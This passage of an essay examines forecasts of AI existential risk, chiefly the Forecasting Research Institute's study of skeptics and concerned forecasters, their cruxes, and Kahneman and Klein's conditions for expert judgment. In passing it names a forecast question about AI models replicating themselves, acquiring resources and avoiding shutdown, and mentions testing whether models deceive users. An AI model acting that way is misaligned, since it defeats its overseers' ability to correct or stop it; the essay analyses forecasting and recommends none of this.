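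Several popular questions had no value as cruxes for the median person in either group, including whether American economic growth would average 4 percent a year to 2030 and whether the US government would require testing of AI before release. The best crux for each group as a whole was whether people like its own members would change their minds. For the skeptics, it was whether the median superforecaster would put the risk of extinction at 5 percent or more. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say that their estimates had halved. Learning that the researchers had said this would not have changed the median skeptic's estimate.

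### The best shared crux

The question that did most to bring the two sides together was whether METR or a similar evaluator would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best models can, "in the wild", devise effective ways to replicate themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being shut down. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI for dangerous capabilities. The median concerned participant thought such a conclusion 25 percent likely, and the median skeptic thought it 1 percent likely. The question was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant.

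FRI illustrates its effect with the median pair, to whom it gave the aliases Blake and Yael:

| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of existential catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% |
| Chance of the evaluators' finding | 15% | 31.5% |
| Risk if they find it | 0.22% | 30.5% |
| Risk if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% |

The gap between Blake and Yael grows from 22.7 points to about 30 if the evaluators find these abilities and shrinks to about 19 if they don't. FRI combined Blake's and Yael's probabilities of this finding into a single estimate of about 22 percent and calculated an expected gap of 21.48 points, a reduction of 5.35 percent. That percentage comes from the logarithmic scale; averaging the two gaps directly gives about 21.7 points. With either method, the expected narrowing comes almost entirely from Yael becoming less worried if the evaluators don't find the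 abilities, rather than from Blake becoming more worried.

A reduction much larger than 5 percent would be difficult to achieve, even with eight weeks' work, because each person expects, on average, to keep their present estimate. If Blake and Yael agreed on how likely the finding was, their expected gap in percentage points could not shrink at all, however dramatic the finding. Rosenberg and colleagues similarly say that people who disagree a lot probably have no single question that would settle much, or they would already disagree less. The 5 percent figure is also a poor guide to how far apart the two will be once the answer is known, since that depends heavily on the answer.

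Participants interpreted even this crux differently. A positive finding would have made some concerned participants less worried, because it would show that evaluators could detect such abilities in time. One skeptic doubted that the abilities would lead to disaster, since a model might only barely have them and people would respond by improving safeguards.

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the events they asked about do not explain most of the disagreement. This seems right for single events, but the researchers did not ask how people would update if several happened together. Several surprises in the same direction could move people much further than one.

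### Over a thousand years

The groups agreed much more about the distant future. The skeptics gave a 90 percent chance, and the concerned group 88 percent, that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95 percent of economically relevant domains by 2100. FRI also asked how likely AI was to cause at least one of three bad outcomes over the next thousand years: extinction, the loss of half the population, or a fall in average well-being to below 4 out of 10. The concerned group's median was 40 percent, and the skeptics' was 30 percent.

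The two groups disagreed about the timing. The concerned group gave 35 percent for the period before 2100 and 1 percent for the years after 2200, while the skeptics gave 7.6 percent and 20 percent. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force determining the future in 2045. The median skeptic's date was 2450, and three skeptics said it would never happen.

The skeptics expected such capable AI by 2100 but thought it would not take over for another 350 years, because some important tasks would still need people, robots would lag behind software, and society might decide not to use the most powerful systems. They gave a roughly 20 percent chance that powerful AI would exist in 2100 but not be widely used, while the concerned group gave 4 percent.

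So part of the dispute is about timing, but the groups agreed less than their shared estimate of 30 to 40 percent suggests. That estimate covers outcomes as different as extinction and an unhappy population, and the groups differed greatly on which was more likely. The concerned group's median probability that an AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100 was 12 percent, while the skeptics' was 0.02 percent. The skeptics gave the higher estimate for a large fall in well-being through human misuse of AI, at 4 percent compared with 2 percent.

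### Different standards of evidence

FRI's last explanation was that the groups disagreed about more than AI. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that long chains of reasoning about the future usually fail. The concerned group started from what happened to other large mammals when a more intelligent species arrived, and was more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. Both accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but the skeptics applied this to the claim that AI would kill everyone, while the concerned group applied it to the claim that humans would go on living safely beside something smarter than themselves.

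The evidence here is mostly what participants wrote and said, so it is less systematic than the forecasts. One commenter on the EA Forum objected that this evidence cannot establish a general difference in worldview unless the concerned group also trusts such arguments on other subjects. Another suggested that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to rely on theory, whatever their temperament, because the historical record favours the other side. FRI's list of open questions includes whether the difference would appear in other debates. Until someone tests that, one can say at most that the groups applied different standards to this question and that eight weeks of discussion did not change those standards.

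### A crux that has been met

One of the ten-minute questions was whether AI would, by 2030, solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize, or an open problem from David Hilbert's 1900 list. The skeptics gave this a 20 percent chance, and the concerned group gave it 10 percent.

It happened in 2026. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reported that an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) dates that solution to September. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is on both lists. He had found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude and written it in 17 million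 lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A day later, the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran a separate check, which finished without errors according to his *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

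By the participants' own estimates, this should hardly affect the dispute. The concerned group's median estimate of the risk was 20 percent if AI solved such a problem and 23.75 percent if it did not. The skeptics' median was 0.12 percent if AI solved one and 0.10 percent if it did not, and at least half of those who answered expected their estimates not to change.

There are two reasons to doubt that they would react so little. First, the question allowed only a yes or no answer, so it did not capture how early a solution might come. A solution more than three years before the deadline is stronger evidence of fast progress than one in December 2029. Second, people predict their own reactions badly. The concerned participants had mostly expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, but three of them later lowered their estimates because of the attention AI was getting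 from policymakers and the public.

The evaluator crux would matter more to the skeptics, whose median estimate would rise tenfold, to 1 percent. To settle it, an evaluator has to conclude by 31 December 2030 that the best models have all three abilities outside the laboratory, so a single alarming incident would not be enough. The detailed criteria are also hard to apply. When the Forecasting Research Institute posted its summary on LessWrong, one reader found several of them confusing and thought that one was much harder to meet than the rest because it would take a team of human engineers.

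### Criticisms

Vague questions were a wider problem. One participant called their own forecast "essentially meaningless" because it depended so much on who would judge the result. Rosenberg and colleagues accept that poor wording may explain why some questions seemed worthless. The clearest reason for caution comes from a question about two AI disasters with growing death tolls. Concerned participants' median estimate of the risk if those disasters happened was 37 percent when they spent ten minutes on the question, but 17 percent, below their starting estimate, when they spent an hour. Participants spent only ten minutes on most of the cruxes, so the exact ranking deserves little trust. FRI's own analysis also found that many cruxes were not reliably better than others.

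FRI selected people because they disagreed, which guaranteed a large gap at the start. This is a reasonable way to find the causes of a disagreement, and FRI kept the groups small so that people could engage deeply. The selection is a problem only when someone quotes the medians, 20 percent and 0.12 percent, as the views of experts and forecasters in general rather than of these 22 people.

The referrals from Open Philanthropy are harder to defend, because a funder with a known interest in AI risk helped choose who would argue that the risk was high. FRI used them because critics of the 2022 tournament had complained that its experts could not make the best case for concern, and this time it wanted people who could. The referrals probably improved the arguments but made the group narrower. Some of the cruxes had a similar problem. For example, a panel chosen by the concerned side would decide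 whether researchers had solved alignment in principle. Both groups gave this a 5 percent chance, but the skeptics saw no reason to update on it.

A more basic objection, which Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge, is that nobody has shown that people can forecast this far ahead or say accurately how they would update. Ezra Karger, one of the study's leaders, defended the use of numbers in the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He argued that politicians and officials already rely on unstated forecasts of these risks, and that it is better to set out what experts and accurate forecasters believe, even if both are wrong. This is a good reason to publish the numbers, but not to rely on them.

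### Compared with Kahneman and Klein

Like the 2009 paper, the study was an adversarial collaboration, and its method descends from Kahneman's. It cites a University of Pennsylvania project devoted to the method when defining the term, and it keeps two parts of Kahneman's protocol. A neutral party ran the discussions, and each side said in advance what would change its mind.

The two projects differ in most other ways. FRI's participants were anonymous, were paid by the hour and worked for eight weeks rather than years. FRI's researchers wrote the account of the participants' disagreement and the participants commented on it, whereas Kahneman and Klein wrote their own.

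The larger difference is that Kahneman and Klein had decades of research to draw on and could each be right about different professions, while FRI's two groups were giving probabilities for the same event, which nobody can check before 2100. The groups came closest to the kind of agreement Kahneman and Klein reached in 2009 on the thousand-year questions, where both could accept that AI might do great harm and still disagree about the risk this century.

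In Kahneman's terms, FRI has completed the first half of a joint test by recording the predictions. Most of the results will arrive by 2030. Participants may then explain away unwelcome results, as Kahneman and Treisman did, but there will be a written record of what they said those results would mean. FRI leaves open how much the side that does better on the 2030 questions should be trusted in its predictions for 2100.

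## Can a judgment about AI risk be expert?

Whichever side does better on FRI's 2030 questions will probably say that it has earned some trust about 2100. Kahneman and Klein's two conditions for skilled intuition suggest that neither side could earn it that way. They did not write about AI, but one can build an argument from their conditions against everyone who puts a number on the risk:

1. Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 are intuitive judgments.
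2. The environment has low validity, because nothing that people can observe today has a known, stable relationship with such a catastrophe.
3. The catastrophe would happen only once, so nobody can get feedback on these estimates in time to learn from it.
4. Therefore nobody has skilled intuition about the risk.

Skill requires both conditions, so anyone who accepts that the estimates are intuitive has to answer the second premise and the third.

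### The arguments and the numbers

People on both sides write out their arguments, and a reader can check whether each step follows from the last. Kahneman and Klein's two conditions apply only to intuitive judgments, so they give no reason to dismiss these arguments.

A reader can even find some mistakes in a long-range estimate without knowing anything about the future. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, give the example of a forecaster who sees a 1 percent chance of nuclear war each year. If *f* is the chance in one year and the years are independent, the chance of at least one war in *T* years is

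1 − (1 − *f*)ᵀ,

which comes to 63.4 percent over a century. Forecasters who average the yearly figures get 1 percent and those who add them get 100 percent. Both are wrong, whether or not 1 percent was a sensible place to start.

The formula does not supply the 1 percent, though, and arguments about AI have the same gap. Suppose a catastrophe requires six things to happen. A reader who gives each an 85 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, ends up at about 38 percent, and one who gives each 60 percent ends up below 5 percent. These readers may agree entirely about the logic but differ in how plausible each step seems to them, and nobody has a procedure for calculating that.

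Kahneman and Klein give an example of how intuition affects deliberate judgment. If people are first asked whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000, their estimates of the average will be about $35,000 higher than those of people first asked about $30,000. Estimating an average takes conscious effort, but the first number affects which cars come to mind. Someone can likewise reason carefully about AI but start from whichever scenarios happen to come to mind.

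In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor, who also wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, examined the explanations that forecasters gave in FRI's 2022 tournament. They report that the forecasters were not using quantitative models, especially for what would happen once powerful AI existed, and were mostly speculating as anyone might. So the first premise is true of the numbers but not of the arguments, which deserve an answer even if the numbers deserve little trust.

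### What experts foresaw 25 years ahead

Kahneman and Klein based their verdict on long-term political forecasting on Tetlock's 2005 study. Most of the forecasts in that study ran for five years or less, and Tetlock and colleagues now say that it contained no data on whether forecasting further ahead is futile. But in a small side project, Tetlock asked in 1988 and 1997 how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. By 2022 he could score all the 25-year answers.

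The score was (*f* − *x*)², where *f* is the forecast and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. On nuclear weapons, specialists averaged 0.034 and other forecasters 0.057. The specialists even beat a rule that was given in advance the rate at which such events would occur. On borders, specialists averaged 0.097 and the others 0.092, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

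The nuclear specialists did almost as well over 25 years as over 5. One measure of their skill is how often they gave a higher probability to a country that went nuclear than to one that didn't. In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), a reply to commentators, Tetlock and colleagues report that the specialists did this 98 percent of the time in their 5-year forecasts and 97 percent in their 25-year forecasts, while the generalists fell from 93 to 89 percent. Tetlock and colleagues accept an explanation from the political scientist Daniel Treisman, who thinks proliferation has more regular causes than border changes do. A country needs certain technology and a motive to build a bomb, whereas borders change for many different reasons.

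This is good evidence that validity isn't always zero over decades, but it is of limited help with AI. Only three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea, changed their status, and there were only four nuclear specialists in 1988 and eleven in 1997. The result also depends partly on luck, since the specialists' advantage would have vanished quickly if Iran had built a bomb and led other states to do the same. A bigger problem is that Tetlock, to give forecasters a fair chance, asked only about kinds of change that had occurred in roughly 5 to 25 percent of cases over 25 years. Nuclear specialists could study countries that had built a bomb or given up trying, but there is no known case of a species building an AI smarter than itself for anyone to study.

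AI does have some regular trends. When FRI scored its 2022 tournament, individual forecasters could not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. But the second premise is about the connection between AI and catastrophe, and a trend in test scores only connects this year's AI with next year's. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal points out that AI has caused too few deaths to establish a trend. Even if there were one, it would describe current AI, not the future systems people worry about. The premise therefore seems true of catastrophe but not of capabilities.

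### Scoring the 2022 tournament

FRI ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were either superforecasters or experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or other threats. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they made and discussed forecasts in four stages, with incentives to be accurate and to write explanations that improved other people's forecasts. Forecasts about 2100 can't be scored until then, so FRI rewarded some long-range answers by how well participants predicted each other's forecasts.

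The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster at 0.38 percent. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. The AI experts also disagreed with each other. A quarter of them gave 12 percent or more, and a quarter gave 0.25 percent or less. Whatever the true risk is, many of their estimates must be far from it, which is a reason to doubt that working on AI teaches people to estimate it.

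By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Four were about how well AI would do on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and both groups had expected less progress than there was. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what happened:

| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
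|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The median expert had expected the Olympiad gold medal in 2030 and the median superforecaster in 2035. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

The experts were more worried about AI than the superforecasters and made better forecasts of its progress, but that does not necessarily make them more likely to be right about extinction. On the climate questions, experts did worse. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts were also further off on how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air. In both fields the experts expected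 faster technological progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI and less accurate for climate technology. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

FRI also found that the more accurate participants held no particular view of long-term risk. The correlations between short-term accuracy and estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because there were only 38 questions and the most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations. If the scores barely separate good forecasters from lucky ones, they can't show much about what good forecasters believe. More questions will resolve in 2030.

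### FRI's expert panel in 2026

FRI now gets quicker feedback from a panel it has surveyed since 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of superforecasters, the general public, and experts, including computer scientists and economists.

The panel has also tended to underestimate AI. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed. A reader commented that this meant solving 5 of 15 problems, and that earlier models had together solved 3 of them, so the jump was less dramatic than it looked.

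The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the panel's experts also gave a 10 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2027. In 2026 an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, as Scientific American reported, and Levent Alpöge used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize problem. Some panelists had given low figures because the prize rules require a two-year wait, so not all the low forecasts were mistakes about mathematics.

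In April 2026, the panel forecast the length of the software tasks that AI could complete with 80 percent success by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The length was then 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR, the evaluator in FRI's best shared crux, measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos.

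Superforecasters may be learning from such surprises. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), superforecasters expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did. Over nine months, they had also raised their estimates of how much AI would affect society by 2040, by about twice as much as the experts had. The panel is not the same group as the tournament's participants, so this evidence is only suggestive.

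In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2 percent if AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, and at 10 percent if it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

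These two figures help to show which part of an estimate can get feedback. Suppose there were only these two scenarios and *r* were the chance of rapid progress. The overall risk would then be

10*r* + 2(1 − *r*) percent.

By 2030 forecasters will know whether progress was rapid, and those who were wrong about *r* can learn from it, but they still won't know whether 10 and 2 were the right numbers to combine with it. A smaller disaster might provide a little evidence. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70 percent. But a few such events over 25 years would fall well short of the prolonged practice and rapid feedback that Kahneman and Klein require. So forecasters can get feedback on one important input, but the third premise still holds for their overall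 estimates.

### Skill at one task and not another

Kahneman and Klein think most professionals have fractionated expertise, meaning that they are skilled at some of their tasks but not others. Weather forecasters, for example, are better at predicting temperature and rain than hail. Kahneman and Klein would therefore not expect AI experts to be equally skilled at everything they do.

Someone who looks for faults in today's AI models is in much the same position as the nurses studied in Klein's tradition. A researcher who suspects that a model will deceive its user in a certain situation can set up that situation and often find out within minutes. After hundreds of attempts, the researcher's hunches about where models fail may well be skilled. Predicting next year's test scores is harder to learn because each answer takes months to arrive and the models keep changing. People who estimate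 the chance of extinction never find out whether their estimates were right.

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala took a similar approach to predictions about AI, judging them by the features of tasks on which experts do well. Shanteau's 1992 review listed such features, including predictable outcomes, plenty of experience, good feedback, and objects that stay the same while the expert learns about them. Estimating the risk of extinction has none of these features. Finding faults in AI models offers good feedback and plenty of practice, but the models soon change.

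Skill at one of these tasks is only limited evidence of skill at another. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine an excellent election forecaster who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody should believe this, because predicting elections has nothing to do with aliens. The tasks in AI overlap, so the comparison is too harsh there. A person who finds faults in models learns how often training produces behaviour that nobody wanted, which matters to several steps in the argument for catastrophe. It is reasonable to trust that person more about those steps.

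Extending that trust to the final number is less reasonable. The researcher learned from models that people could inspect and switch off, but the estimate is about systems that might prevent people from doing either. By Hogarth's test, the setting in which the researcher learned is badly mismatched with the one being judged. This is also the kind of overreach that worried Kahneman.

### Why a formula can't replace the experts

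Kahneman and Klein recommend using a formula when validity is low, but a formula has to be based on many similar cases, and there are none for AI catastrophe.

Narayanan and Kapoor explain what is missing by comparing AI with asteroids. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. This gives them a rough probability for a disaster nobody has seen, because the same physics applies to small and large rocks.

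People estimating AI risk have used animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as comparisons. A forecaster can get very different numbers depending on which one they choose. None of them includes a case of someone building a superintelligent AI or losing control of it, which are the main uncertainties. A formula would also need to stay valid as conditions change, and AI changes every few months.

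Goldberg fitted equations to clinicians' judgments, and the equations were more accurate than the clinicians. He could show this because he knew which patients were psychotic. A researcher could likewise show a forecaster of AI risk hundreds of imaginary futures and fit an equation to the answers, which would remove the inconsistency in the forecaster's judgments. But without known outcomes, nobody could tell whether the equation was right or just consistently wrong.

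Averaging has the same weakness, because it doesn't remove errors that everyone shares. In FRI's tournament, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's because people's random errors cancelled out. But Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that estimates of AI risk contain many shared errors, partly because people who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to work on it.

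### Using the estimates anyway

Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments relying on these estimates, though not to people making them for research or private decisions. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and that a number without a method behind it doesn't provide one. They accept forecasts of AI milestones, where people can build up a track record.

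They argue that a track record cannot help with extinction, even in principle. Two forecasters could both know the true probability of every event, but one of them might never forecast less than 1 percent. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their forecasts would differ on only one event in a hundred, and by at most one percentage point. For a minimum forecast of *ε*, telling them apart takes around 1/*ε*⁴ forecasts with a logarithmic score and 1/*ε*⁶ with the squared score that Tetlock used. With a minimum of 1 percent, that is around a hundred million and a trillion forecasts, respectively.

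This shows that nobody can use a track record to choose between 1 percent and one in a million. The same argument doesn't apply to the much larger gap in FRI's 2023 study, between 20 percent and 0.12 percent. A forecaster who kept giving 20 percent to things that almost never happen would score poorly after a few dozen questions, but nobody has a few dozen similar questions to ask.

Molly Hickman, who had worked on FRI's 2023 study, disagreed about policy. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), she argued that probabilities for rare and unique events are useful in general and can help governments. The strongest reason is that a government can't avoid judging the risk, since leaving AI alone treats the risk as low enough to accept. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, accepts that experts' guesses may be the best evidence available, but he wants analysts to describe uncertainty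 in other ways as well.

How much an unreliable risk estimate matters depends on the decision. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that make sense across a range of estimates, so choosing them doesn't require knowing whose estimate is right. Some of the skeptics in the 2023 study would probably agree. One of them thought that a 1 percent chance of 60 percent of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25 percent chance. An unreliable estimate is most harmful when a costly policy is worthwhile at a 10 percent risk but not at 0.1 percent.

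The lack of expertise is not a reason to think the risk is low. Someone who predicts every year that humanity will survive will be right every year until an extinction, even if the risk is high. People who put the risk at 0.12 percent have had no more feedback on their judgment than people who put it at 20 percent.

It is also not a reason to prefer the superforecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024 that anyone who did use these numbers should use the superforecasters' numbers, since trained forecasters had done better than specialists in earlier research. When FRI scored the two groups' forecasts a year later, it found them equally accurate overall, with the experts closer to the actual results on AI.

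Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. One reader of their essay asked how they could know that if estimates of the risk are so unreliable. They put the burden of proof on people who want to restrict others' freedom, which may be a good principle for a democracy but isn't evidence about what AI will do.
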